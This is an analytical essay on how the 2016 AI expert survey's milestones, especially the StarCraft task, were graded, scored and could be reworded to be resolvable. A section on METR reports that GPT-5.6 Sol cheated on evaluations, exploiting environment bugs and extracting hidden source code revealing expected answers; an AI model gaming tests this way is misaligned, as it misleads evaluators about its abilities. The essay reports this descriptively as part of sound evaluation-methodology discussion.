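Alexander's table reflects a discussion with Levermore, so it is not an independent check on Levermore's. Before that discussion, they disagreed on five of the 32 milestones: StarCraft, the history essay, translation, transcription, and a machine explaining its moves in a game. Levermore then changed position on StarCraft and explaining moves, and Alexander on translation and transcription. Their tables now differ only on the essay, which Alexander counts as achieved. The original five disagreements are a better guide to how far careful graders differ when they work separately.

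### Levermore's count and score

Grace and colleagues had hoped the milestones would provide evidence about "the reliability of individual experts". Levermore instead took the median answer for each task under the fixed-probabilities framing, so he graded a kind of composite respondent.

He judged that 10 of the 32 milestones had happened by February 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 15. The interval extends further above 10 than below it, which fits his view that he was probably undercounting.

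To tell whether ten was more or fewer than the experts expected, Levermore had to work out their forecast for 5.5 years after the survey, the cut-off under his rule. The medians gave only a range for each task's chance of being achieved by then. Four tasks had less than a 10% chance, 20 had between 10 and 49%, seven had between 50 and 89%, and one had reached 90%. The lowest figures in these ranges imply about six successes and the highest about 17. He estimated each task's chance by eye and got a total of roughly nine. Joining each task's published dates with straight lines gives 9.2, which supports his estimate.

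For the Brier score, he used a cruder method, rounding each forecast down to the nearest probability that respondents had been asked about and rounding anything below 10% up to 10%. A task with a 10% chance at three years and a 50% chance at ten therefore counted as 10%. The calculation below applies this method to his published table, using his revised verdicts.

| Forecast counted as | Tasks | Achieved | Total squared error |
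|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 | 6 × 0.81 + 18 × 0.01 = 5.04 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 | 7 × 0.25 = 1.75 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| All | 32 | 10 | 6.80 |

Dividing 6.80 by 32 gives 0.2125, which matches the 0.21 that Levermore reported.

He compared this score with simple alternatives. Someone who answered 50% to everything would score 0.25, and someone who picked at random among 10, 50 and 90% would average 0.36. When he shuffled the experts' forecasts among the tasks, the score was 0.31, which he took as slight evidence that the experts knew which areas would advance fastest.

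That last comparison makes the experts look slightly better than they should, because he shuffled only once. Averaged over all possible shuffles, his rule scores about 0.27. A forecaster who knew that ten tasks would succeed, but not which ones, could have put 31% on each and scored 0.215, almost the same as the experts. But the experts did have some idea which tasks would succeed, since half of the eight tasks they rated at 50% or more had happened, compared with a quarter of the others.

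### What the StarCraft verdict does to the scores

Levermore's first version gave the experts a score of 0.19. Two days later he changed two verdicts, StarCraft from true to false and explaining moves from false to true. The number of achieved milestones stayed at ten, but the score rose to 0.21.

The StarCraft change contributed nothing to that rise. Respondents had given the task a 50% chance at five years and 90% at ten, so the forecast at 5.5 years counts as 50%. Its squared error is 0.25 whether or not the task is marked as achieved.

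The whole change in the score came from the task of explaining moves in a game, for which the forecast counts as a 10% chance. When Levermore marked that task achieved, its squared error rose from 0.01 to 0.81. Averaged over 32 tasks, this raised the score by 0.025, from 0.1875 to 0.2125. The evidence for marking the task achieved was fairly casual. Alexander had pointed to a program that negotiates in the board game Diplomacy, and to a partial game of chess in which ChatGPT explained its moves before it started making illegal ones. Levermore then played Scrabble with ChatGPT, asked it to imagine watching an Atari game, and was "just about convinced enough".

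The StarCraft verdict barely changes the total score, even without rounding. A straight line between the 50% and 90% dates puts the StarCraft forecast at 54%, and doing the same for every task gives a total score of 0.216 if StarCraft is marked false and 0.214 if it is marked true. The verdict also makes little difference to whether the experts' 50% forecasts look well judged. Of the seven tasks at 50%, three had happened if StarCraft is false and four if it is true, and no other count out of seven is as close to half.

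The verdict matters more for the imagined forecasters whom Levermore used as a comparison. He asked how the experts would have scored if all their dates had been 1.5 times later, or 1.5 times sooner. With later dates, StarCraft reaches even odds only after 7.5 years, so at 5.5 years it counts as 10%. With sooner dates it still counts as 50%. Applying his published rule to his table, and keeping all his other revised verdicts, gives these scores:

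| Forecasters | StarCraft counted as | Score if false | Score if true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' own dates | 50% | 0.213 | 0.213 |
| Dates 1.5 times later | 10% | 0.243 | 0.268 |
| Dates 1.5 times sooner | 50% | 0.253 | 0.253 |

Forecasters who predicted later dates do slightly better than those who predicted sooner dates if the StarCraft task is graded as not achieved, and slightly worse if it is graded as achieved. The experts do better than both groups either way.

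Levermore's own scores for the two imagined groups are somewhat higher, and his published rule does not reproduce them exactly, but they show the same reversal. In the body of the first version, later dates scored 0.27 and sooner dates 0.26. (The summary swaps these figures.) In the revised version, later dates scored 0.26 and sooner dates 0.29. Both groups counted explaining moves as 10%, so the new verdict on that task should have raised their scores equally, and the change in their order must come from StarCraft.

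Alexander's simpler tally is sensitive in the same way. He found that the experts had dated six milestones too early and six too late. Six milestones had reached their even-odds date without success, and StarCraft is one of them. If he had accepted 2018 as the year a machine achieved it, he would have counted five dates as too early and seven as too late, and the experts would have looked a little too cautious. (His table gives their StarCraft date as 2020, although five years from the survey is 2021, the date he gives for other five-year forecasts.)

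The StarCraft verdict therefore mainly affects whether the experts' dates appear too early or too late, and hardly affects how accurate they appear in 2023. It will matter more in a review of the ten-year forecasts, where StarCraft counts as a 90% forecast. Under the same rule, a "false" verdict would make the experts' score 0.025 worse than a "true" one.

A difference of 0.025 is small compared with the uncertainty about the other verdicts. If only seven milestones had really been achieved, and all three changed verdicts were on tasks counted as 10%, the experts' score would be 0.14. If 15 had been achieved, and all five extra successes were on such tasks, the score would be 0.34, worse than Levermore's shuffled forecasts. These cases are extreme, but they show how much the score depends on the grader.

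### Three other disputed tasks

The graders also argued about writing code, writing a school essay and transcribing speech. Each of these tasks counts as 10% in Levermore's scoring, so each verdict changed the experts' score by 0.025, more than the StarCraft verdict did. The experts would score 0.16 if all three were marked false and 0.24 if all three were marked true.

To meet the coding milestone, a system must write readable Python code for an algorithm such as quicksort, a standard method for sorting a list. In the survey's wording, the system is "given only" a specification of what counts as a sorted list and some examples of lists going through quicksort. Levermore counted the task as achieved because of Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model. Stein-Perlman objected strongly, because language models learn from public code, which includes many finished copies of quicksort. Levermore replied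 that "given" refers to what the system receives with the task, and that the wording would have been "trained only on" if it were meant to limit training.

Levermore also read the StarCraft question as limiting what the program may use during a match. The same word caused trouble in both questions, but his reading settles only the coding one, because Codex had finished learning beforehand and could then work from the specification, while AlphaStar was still receiving lists of units as it played.

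Stein-Perlman also doubted a related milestone, on sorting very long lists, but later deferred to Levermore, who had found a machine-learning sorting program that was not a language model. Levermore said nobody had tried to find fault with his reasoning on this milestone, so the verdict rests on his judgement alone.

The task called for a high-school history essay that "would receive high grades and pass plagiarism detectors". Alexander was surprised that Levermore had marked this false, since writing such essays seemed a central use of ChatGPT. Levermore answered that if ChatGPT had earned high marks, someone would probably have said so in public by then. The examples he had found were poor, including two history essays that a teacher had given 9 out of 20 or lower. A reader then had ChatGPT answer the survey's sample question, on whaling and the industrial revolution, and sent the result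 to a friend who teaches history. She gave it 5 out of 9 and thought it might deserve a 6.

People can disagree about what counts as a high grade, just as they can about who counts as one of the best players. The essay dispute was also about timing. Levermore soon agreed that Microsoft's Bing chatbot was good enough, but he kept his verdict because the chatbot came out after his February 2023 cut-off. He calculated that including it would bring the total to 11 milestones and the experts' score to 0.24. Alexander listed the task as achieved in 2023, so their tables differ.

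Alexander planned to mark the transcription task false because AI did not match the best human transcribers, but he had misremembered the standard. The survey requires AI only to match a typical human, and Alexander agreed after Levermore pointed this out. Levermore argued that OpenAI's speech-recognition model Whisper probably did better than ordinary people, since it came close to professional transcribers.

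But the survey's task also includes a variety of accents and a noisy environment. Another reader tried Whisper on a clear recording and was impressed that it correctly wrote "Hyderabad" where YouTube's captions had "hyper bus and". On a noisy recording with several accents, he thought it did worse than a typical person, and he would have marked the task false if Whisper was the best system available. A grader who tests only clear recordings overlooks a condition of the task, as does one who counts AlphaStar's wins but ignores the video requirement.

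Many of the milestones thus share vague standards, forgotten conditions and doubts about what a system may learn from. But a new StarCraft test is unusually hard to run. Anyone with an internet connection could ask ChatGPT for an essay or play Whisper a noisy recording, and if the result was borderline, a better model was soon released. A StarCraft test would require a strong program that plays from the screen and several of the world's best players with time for a long match.

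AlphaStar's speed cap also makes the existing evidence harder to interpret, because a grader has to guess how many of its ladder losses would have been wins without the cap. Nobody slowed Whisper down to make the contest fair to human typists, so graders could judge its ability fairly directly from its errors.

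## What researchers answered when asked again

AI Impacts asked researchers the StarCraft question again in 2022 and 2023, long after AlphaStar's matches, and the typical answer still put the task years in the future. This is indirect evidence that the task has not been achieved, because someone who expects it to become feasible in three years implies that no lab could do it within a year now. However, the same researchers also gave future dates for tasks that AI had already done, which weakens this evidence.

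### The later StarCraft forecasts

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a paper that appeared in the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research in 2025, describe both surveys. The first ran from 12 June to 3 August 2022 and went to authors from the same two conferences as in 2016. The second, in October 2023, added four more publication venues. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* mentions a small number of changes to the questions since 2016, but the StarCraft wording stayed the same, including the video condition. (A separate survey in 2019 changed it.)

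| Survey | Respondents | Answers on StarCraft | Date for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 24 | 2021 (median), 2022 (fitted curves) |
| 2022 | 738 | About 90 at most | 2025 (median) |
| 2023 | 2,778 | About 250 | 2028 or earlier (fitted curves) |

The figure of 90 assumes that each person saw four of the 32 tasks, as in the other two surveys.

The 2025 date comes from Alexander, who lists StarCraft as having moved back five years since 2016. He counts from 2020, but the survey's median was 2021, which makes the move four years. For 2023, the paper shows StarCraft only as a point on a chart of tasks in date order. StarCraft is 13th, just ahead of building a website that handles payments. Respondents gave AI at least a 50% chance of building the website by 2028, so the StarCraft date can't be later than that.

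The 2025 and 2028 forecasts, made a year apart, are not directly comparable, because the first is a median and the second comes from fitted curves, which tend to give later dates. Grace and colleagues made a fairer comparison between people who answered under the fixed-probabilities framing in each year. The 2023 group put StarCraft about half a year further off, but the confidence interval ran from 0.9 years nearer to 1.8 years further, so there was no clear change. Over the same period, forecasts for 21 of the 32 tasks moved nearer. Among the shorter-term tasks included in both surveys, StarCraft is last on the chart that sorts them by how much nearer they came.

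AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports on the group's 2024 survey, but the dates in the table come from the first three surveys.

Grace and colleagues kept all the old tasks "regardless of whether the authors would judge them to be already achieved", so that they could compare answers across years. The question's return therefore doesn't mean that AI Impacts considered StarCraft unsolved. The paper's short name for the task ends "given only video of screen", but the word "only" is not in the question that respondents saw. The added word is a small clue that the team reads the video condition strictly, like Korzekwa, who is one of the paper's authors.

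### Poker and ChatGPT

Because the 2022 survey kept the old tasks, Alexander could check how researchers answer when a task has already been done. His best example is poker, where his judges thought Pluribus had met the milestone in 2019 by beating strong players, including a World Series of Poker champion. Yet the median forecast in 2022 was that a machine would be able to win the World Series in 2027. He dates two other achievements, sorting unfamiliar images into classes and writing code for quicksort, to 2021, but respondents in 2022 expected them in 2025.

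Alexander considered whether these were unfair trick questions. A few people did answer zero years, but others may have assumed that nobody would ask about a finished task and concluded that they had misunderstood the question. To test this, he looked for tasks that no system had publicly done when the survey closed but that a system did very soon afterwards. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, a little under four months after the survey (he says three), and his judges ruled that it met five of the milestones. Respondents had predicted that these would take five, four, five, ten and nine years.

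Under the survey's definition, these forecasts were even further off than he says. He gives the right answer as three months, but a task is feasible once a lab could do it in less than a year. If OpenAI released a system in November that did these things, they were already feasible in the summer, so the right answer was zero.

Alexander counts nine milestones as achieved by early 2023, and for eight of them the 2022 respondents had thought there was less than a 10% chance of success so early. The correlation between the tasks they expected soonest and the tasks AI achieved was also weak, at 0.1 to 0.2, and the task they expected first was Angry Birds.

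All of this assumes the judges graded correctly, and the ChatGPT verdicts are open to challenge. The forecast distances match five tasks in Alexander's table: sorting long lists, answering two kinds of easily looked-up factual question, answering questions with no definite answer, and explaining a program's moves in a game. Levermore credited the sorting task to a program that was not a language model, and he was barely convinced about explaining moves. Both look-up tasks require a system to answer better than an expert, "having found the answers on the internet". ChatGPT could not search the internet when it came out, so a judge who passes it on those tasks has ignored that condition.

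The verdict on poker is firmer. Beating strong players at a table may be different from winning a large tournament, but it is hard to believe that the difference amounted to eight more years of research.

### Why people gave late dates

Many respondents may not have known the results, and a researcher who had never heard of Pluribus would have little reason to answer zero. The survey assigned tasks at random, so a computer vision specialist could easily be asked about poker or StarCraft. Alexander suggests that many of these experts might never have thought in exact terms about when human-level AI will arrive, and they may have been just as unfamiliar with a game outside their field.

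The 2023 survey allows a rough test of this explanation. By then ChatGPT had been public for more than ten months, and very few AI researchers can have missed it. If people had given late dates in 2022 only because they did not know what such a system could do, their forecasts for the five ChatGPT tasks should have dropped almost to zero. The table shows Alexander's 2022 medians beside the changes Grace and colleagues measured under the fixed-probabilities framing. These changes are differences in trimmed means, averages that leave out the most extreme answers. The last column gives the probability of a change at least that large occurring by chance if opinion had stayed the same.

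| Task | Years ahead in 2022 | Years nearer in 2023 | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting very long lists | 5 | 0.9 | 56% |
| Short factual questions | 4.5 | 1.6 | 16% |
| Open-ended factual questions | 5 | 2.3 | 4% |
| Questions with no definite answer | 10 | 5.0 | 3% |
| Explaining a program's moves | 9 | 1.8 | 25% |
| Poker | 5 | 1.0 | 37% |
| StarCraft | 3 | −0.5 | 52% |

Forecast dates for the five ChatGPT tasks did move closer, but only two of the changes are hard to attribute to chance. Subtracting one column from the other gives only a rough idea of the 2023 forecasts, because medians and trimmed means are different averages. Even so, respondents evidently thought most of these tasks were still years away, whereas Alexander's judges thought ChatGPT had already achieved them. Ignorance can't explain this disagreement, as it may explain the poker answers, because the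 respondents had surely seen ChatGPT.

A strict reading of the wording can explain these answers. The milestones contain words like "any" and "best", and a researcher who takes them literally can find something that ChatGPT gets wrong. For StarCraft, no public system had beaten top players from video in 2022 or 2023, so a strict reader could know about AlphaStar and still say "three years". Nobody asked respondents how they understood the question, so there is no way to tell strict readers from those who had never heard of AlphaStar.

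It is also plausible that people assumed a task on the list must be unfinished. Alexander's ChatGPT comparison shows that researchers give late dates even where this assumption would be correct, since nobody had publicly done those tasks yet. That does not rule out an effect on the poker answers. People could easily have had a distant date in mind and pushed it a little further because being asked suggested that the task was unfinished.

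Alexander's preferred explanation is that people habitually pick a number of years that sounds reasonable. He starts from Platt's Law, the observation that people tend to forecast transformative AI about 30 years away, whenever they make the forecast. In the same way, people can say "six years" in either 2016 or 2022 to mean that a problem is hard but possible. If he is right, the 2016 forecasts looked good partly because progress happened to take about as long as people usually guess.

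Alexander found that the predicted dates moved later by a median of three years between the two surveys. This is halfway between the six years we would expect if researchers gave the same number of years out of habit, and the zero we would expect if they had stable views and learned nothing new.

The dates moved much more for tasks that had been expected by 2022. In his table, nine of the 32 tasks, including StarCraft, had been forecast in 2016 for 2022 or earlier. Their dates moved later by a median of 5.5 years, compared with one year for the other 23. Part of this difference is unavoidable, because nobody in 2022 can forecast that something will happen in 2020. Respondents who did not think such a task was already feasible had to name a later date, regardless of any habit. So the pattern fits Alexander's theory best for overdue tasks, whose dates would have moved somewhat anyway.

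The predicted wait for individual tasks also changed. For StarCraft it fell from five years to three, while for poker it rose from three to five. Only about 45 of the 2022 respondents had also taken part in 2016, so the change is weak evidence about whether individuals repeated their old answers.

There is other evidence that people answered without much thought. In 2023 the two framings still produced different forecasts, with later dates when the question fixed the years. Grace and colleagues also removed answers from 196 people, about 7% of respondents, who gave probabilities that fell over time, such as a lower chance of a task being achieved within 20 years than within ten. Grace and colleagues treat the framing effects as evidence against the forecasts' accuracy, but add that averages of many noisy guesses can still be fairly accurate, and that AI researchers are among the people best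 placed to guess.

### What the dates say about StarCraft

A strict reading of the StarCraft task is enough to explain its forecast date, without assuming that respondents were careless or uninformed. But the poker answers show that respondents would probably have given a similar date even if AI had already achieved the task. All the tasks that Alexander's judges considered done before the 2022 survey received median dates at least three years ahead, and so did most of the unfinished ones. A grader who was 60% confident that the StarCraft task was feasible should therefore still be about 60% confident after reading the forecasts.

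If people tend to give future dates for finished tasks, the larger 2023 sample does not help much. Having 250 answers instead of 24 makes the average more precise, but the average still reflects that tendency.

A single date also hides how much people disagreed. Suppose 40% of respondents think StarCraft is already feasible, and the other 60% each give a smooth curve that reaches even odds after eight years. If the curves are exponential, the average across all respondents crosses 50% after about two years. A reader who saw only that date would think researchers expect success in about two years, a view none of them holds.

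The individual answers would be more informative, especially the number of people who answered zero. Alexander mentions that a few did so for finished tasks but gives no count, and nobody seems to have published one for StarCraft. His median of three years means that at least half of the people asked for a number of years in 2022 answered three or more, so at most half answered zero. The anonymised answers from both surveys are public, so anyone could do the count. Only the fixed-probabilities group could answer zero, which leaves roughly 45 people in 2022 and 125 in 2023. The others gave probabilities for ten or more years ahead, and "100% within ten years" could mean that the task is done or that it soon will be.

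If many respondents answered zero, that would be better evidence than any of the published dates, because they must have resisted the suggestion that a task on the list is unfinished. It would still be unclear whether they believed a lab could win from video or were thinking of AlphaStar and overlooked the condition.

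## Wording a question so that it can be settled

In late 2019, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues ran a new survey of machine-learning researchers that reused 18 of the 2016 milestones, described in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). The 2016 survey had asked when a leading lab would be able to do each task. The new one asked when the task would be "achieved and made public", so that people could determine more objectively whether forecasts like the StarCraft one had come true. It also asked for chances within 1, 5 and 10 years instead of 10, 20 and 50, so the first forecasts fell due in 2020.

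StarCraft was not one of the tasks in the 2019 survey. The paper's appendix gives the wording of every milestone in that survey, and the only StarCraft dates in its tables come from 2016. Zhang and colleagues explain that they left out poker because a program had already won at it, but they give no reason for leaving out StarCraft. They evidently did not think AI had achieved it. They count two of the 2016 milestones, poker and Atari, as achieved by January 2022, and they discuss StarCraft among the tasks that were close or perhaps already feasible, because AlphaStar had not beaten the very best players.

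They also write that AlphaStar used "video input", when it actually received lists of units. Anyone who graded the 2016 forecast from their summary would think AlphaStar had met the video condition.

### What "achieved and made public" gains and loses

A grader who uses the 2019 wording only has to look for a published success, not imagine what a rich lab could do in a year. Publication also gives each success a date, though that date may be later than the success itself. According to Korzekwa, someone asked Vinyals on 3 November 2018 whether people could play AlphaStar that day, and he answered that it was "still a bit early in the research". AlphaStar beat TLO 39 days later, and DeepMind showed the games to the public six weeks after that, on 24 January 2019. Under the 2019 wording, the January date counts.

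The disadvantage is that each forecast now combines a guess about AI with a guess about what labs will choose to attempt and publish. Suppose one researcher gives a 90% chance that a task will be feasible in five years, and a 10% chance that some lab will have done it and published the result if it is feasible. Another researcher gives 10% for the first and 90% for the second. Both should forecast 9%, although they disagree widely about whether AI will be able to do the task.

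This also makes the two surveys hard to compare. Zhang and colleagues point out that a public success is harder to reach than feasibility, so if respondents in the later survey gave it an earlier date than the 2016 respondents gave for feasibility, they must have been more optimistic. The dates were earlier for 13 of the 18 shared milestones, though few of the individual shifts were statistically significant. A later date could mean either that researchers had become more pessimistic or that they expected labs to take a while to attempt the task. The even-odds date for Angry Birds, for example, moved from 2020 to 2022.

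The paper also compares the 2016 forecasts with events. Its model of those forecasts implied about 3.9 successes by January 2022, while the paper counts two, a difference that chance could explain. But like Levermore's rule, this comparison uses public successes to test forecasts of what would be feasible.

The change also left other parts of the wording open. The Atari milestone says "all Atari games", but Zhang and colleagues credit it to DeepMind's Agent57, which beat the human benchmark on a standard set of 57 games. They did better with Angry Birds, where a program now had to beat the best humans at the "Man vs Machine Challenge" of the annual competition. The competition supplies opponents and a referee, but a program cannot count if its developers never enter it. Zhang and colleagues had wanted milestones that were important, easy to understand and possible to resolve, but they concede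 that "Not all three criteria could be achieved at once."

### StarCraft questions on Metaculus

Forecasting sites usually go further and write out what would count as a yes. Metaculus has had several questions on StarCraft, and they show how much the answer depends on the opponent.

For the Metaculus question *When will an AI system score an impressive defeat*, 258 people forecast when an AI would beat a professional StarCraft player. Their median date was August 2019. Metaculus resolved the question as 24 January 2019, the day of DeepMind's broadcast. AlphaStar lost its only live game that day, so Metaculus must have counted its wins from December.

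A harder question, *When will an AI defeat one of the top-10 StarCraft 2 players?*, by the user SynthBioWpnsKill1GHum2050, opened in November 2019 and drew 154 forecasters. In December 2023 the site resolved it as later than 30 November 2023, the last date it covered. The two verdicts are consistent, because MaNa was not in the top ten.

Even "top ten" can be disputed. The question opened about two weeks after AlphaStar apparently beat Serral, so that win may have come too early to count. But Huang and colleagues reported ROA-Star's 3–2 win over herO in 2023. If herO was in the top ten across all races, someone could argue that an AI had met the condition in time.

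It also matters whether "defeat" means winning a match or a single game. The ladder version of AlphaStar, playing Protoss, would have about a 10% chance of winning one game against a player rated 7,000. If it played one game against each of ten such players, it would lose nine on average but have a 65% chance of winning at least one. A program could therefore pass a single-game test while being far weaker than every player it faced.

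The easiest of these questions to settle was Metaculus' *Will the SAIDA Starcraft bot win the Student Starcraft AI Tournament?* (2019). Its 33 forecasters put the chance at 50%, and it resolved "No". A tournament has an official winner, so the result needs no interpretation, but it doesn't show how bots compare with human players. The main objection to precise criteria is that question writers tend to choose what they can measure, and may end up with a clear answer to something few people wanted to know.

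Irpan dealt with a disputed condition by making a separate forecast for each way it could turn out. In February 2019 he predicted that if DeepMind took away AlphaStar's view of the whole map and added no other restriction, AlphaStar would be able to beat any professional in a best-of-five series within a year, in any match-up and on any maps. If DeepMind also limited its APM, he thought success was less likely but still more than 50% likely. DeepMind did tighten the limits, so he set the first forecast aside. This method lets people who disagree about speed limits agree on how a forecast turned out, but some forecasts are never tested.

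### Conditions on cost and reliability

A question can also include a cost limit or a minimum success rate. The 2016 StarCraft question requires success "at least 50% of the time", but its only limit on cost is what a very rich lab could afford.

Cost limits exclude successes that are too expensive for anyone to repeat, but they are hard to define. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two figures for what a human costs. ARC Prize paid people about $12.78 for each puzzle game they attempted in its benchmark. It also estimates that the energy a person's brain uses on one game would cost 0.067 cents as electricity. A rule that a machine must be "as cheap as a human" could refer to either figure, and the first is about 19,000 times the second.

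High reliability takes many trials to demonstrate. To show with 95% confidence that a system succeeds at least 99% of the time, someone has to run about 300 trials without a failure. That is reasonable for software that sorts lists, but no StarCraft professional is going to play 300 games for a benchmark.

### Judges named in advance

A list of criteria can't cover every case, and the 2016 survey team could hardly have foreseen a program that had to use a camera for enemy units but not for its own. Judges can deal with such a case by asking what the question was meant to find out. If the judges are named in advance, forecasters at least know whose opinion they are predicting.

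With several judges, the majority can also outvote one judge's mistake. If three judges were each right 80% of the time, independently of the others, the majority would be right about 90% of the time. But judges who discuss their verdicts are not independent, and Alexander and Levermore each changed verdicts after talking to the other. There may also be no right answer to a question such as who counts as "the best". Forecasters who understand AI equally well can then score differently because one of them guessed the judges' preferences.

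A majority can also hide disagreement. If Korzekwa, Alexander and Levermore had been a panel, and Korzekwa had kept his 2019 view, they would have voted 2–1 against marking StarCraft as achieved on 1 March 2023 and 3–0 two days later, for different reasons. Judges should therefore publish their reasons. A question with a ten-year deadline also needs reserve judges, because some of the original ones may lose interest or go to work for an AI lab.

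### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

The conditions of a test can decide the answer even when the measurements are careful. In the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, a player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. In September 2026, ARC Prize reported that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with one harness (the software that connects a model to a test) and 99.9% with another.

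With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. The two top scores came from different reasoning settings, but the gap was nearly as large at the maximum setting, 62.7% against 98.6%.

OpenAI had already objected to ARC Prize's generic harness in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped its oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI changed both settings, the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. OpenAI argued that tests should use the same settings as its products. ARC Prize defends the generic harness because it puts every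 company's models under the same conditions. ARC Prize now publishes both scores with labels.

A forecast that some AI would pass 50% on ARC-AGI-3 by September 2026 is true with either harness, but whether a forecast that it would pass 90% is true depends on which harness the forecaster meant. Reports soon left out the harness, much as press reports of the 2016 survey left out the video condition. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* found that many outlets, including TNW itself, had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%.

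This resembles the dispute over AlphaStar's unit lists, since both concern what passes between the game and the program. But people remember their own reasoning from one move to the next, so the more generous harness arguably brings a model closer to human conditions, while AlphaStar's interface took it further from them by supplying facts that a player cannot see. The evidence about Astra is also much better, because ARC Prize ran the same model with both harnesses. DeepMind never published games in which AlphaStar played from the screen, so nobody knows how much the lists helped.

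ARC Prize also avoided having to decide who counts as a good human player. It tested about 500 members of the public and, for each level, used the median number of actions among those who finished as its standard. That standard is much lower than "the best human players", but it is unambiguous.

### METR's three ways to score cheating

METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had a similar problem when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same kind of harness, and the result depended on how it scored the attempts that involved cheating.

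| Cheating attempts count as | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Nothing (METR discards them) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. Without a reliable measurement, it concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, which is the kind of general judgement that a panel would make.

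The closest parallel in StarCraft is speed. Suppose a grader disallows any five-second burst of fighting above 450 actions per minute. AlphaStar exceeded that limit in all five of its wins over MaNa. If those games count as losses, AlphaStar won none of six. If they count as wins, it won five of six, or 83%. If the grader discards them, at most one game remains, the January match, which AlphaStar lost.

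But it would be unfair to call AlphaStar's speed cheating, because AlphaStar stayed within the cap DeepMind had given it, whereas METR's rules excluded the model's tricks. Critics complain that DeepMind set the cap too high. A StarCraft question could prevent this argument by stating how fast a program may play. METR also believes that the wording of a task's instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a clear rule may change how a program plays as well as how people score it.

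### The StarCraft question, rewritten

Here is one way to write the 2016 question so that people could settle it:

> By 31 December 2028, will a developer publish a match in which one StarCraft II program, playing from live video of the screen, wins at least 25 of 50 counted games against five of the ten highest-ranked players in the world?

The rules below would go with it.

| Matter | Rule | Effect on the 2016 meaning |
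|---|---|---|
| Input | Live video only, with no pauses and no data from the game program; no limits on training | None, on a strict reading |
| Output | Key presses and mouse movements, which software may send | Slightly narrower, since the survey did not mention output |
| Speed | No limit, but the judges report whether the program ever passed 350 APM over five seconds | None |
| Opponents | Five of Aligulac's top ten on a date fixed beforehand, each with their main race and own equipment | Chooses one reading of "the best" |
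| Number of games | 20 against each opponent, of which the last ten count | Chooses one reading of "50% of the time" |
| Time to adapt | A week with the replays after the tenth game, while the program stays the same | Stricter, since the survey did not mention preparation |
| Publication | All replays and screen recordings, by the deadline | **Changes the question from "feasible" to "done"** |
| Judges | Three named people with no ties to the developer, plus reserves, who publish their reasons | None, unless they have to fill a gap in the rules |

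The publication rule changes the meaning most, because a "no" could mean only that no lab had tried. To keep the original question as well, the judges could estimate, at the deadline, the probability that one of the best-resourced labs could have passed the test within a year. Someone could then score old forecasts against that probability. If the judges said 60%, a forecast of 90% would have an expected Brier score of 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81, or 0.33. The score would still depend on opinion, but the opinion would come from named people on a fixed date.

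Fifty counted games are enough to exclude most programs that fall well short of a 50% win rate. A program with a true win rate of 35% has about a 2% chance of winning at least 25 of 50 games, compared with 12% for at least 10 of 20. A program with a true rate of exactly 50% would pass only 56% of the time, and one with a true rate of 60% would pass about 94% of the time.

Counting only the later games gives opponents time to find a weakness. Suppose a program wins 90% of its first five games against each opponent, but only 10% after the opponent has found a weakness. It would win only about five of the 50 games that count.

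The speed rule follows the 2016 wording in setting no limit, but it gives readers who assume one the information they need. Korzekwa found that 350 APM is the top of the usual range for professionals in combat, and the judges can check the program's speed from the replays. If a program passed the test but exceeded 350 APM, the fairer contest, with a speed limit, would remain undecided. A developer who wanted to satisfy everyone would therefore have to train the program to play more slowly.

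The judges also need to be able to see the games without asking the developer for permission. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the right to review and approve its post about the evaluation. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight that the public can rely on.

The biggest weakness of the rewritten question is that a lab would have to build a program that plays from video and persuade five of the world's best players to play 20 games each against it. Few labs have shown interest in such a match since 2019, so the answer would probably be "no" even if AI were good enough to win. A five-game match against one leading player would be much easier to arrange, but it would leave many of the same doubts as AlphaStar's games against Serral.
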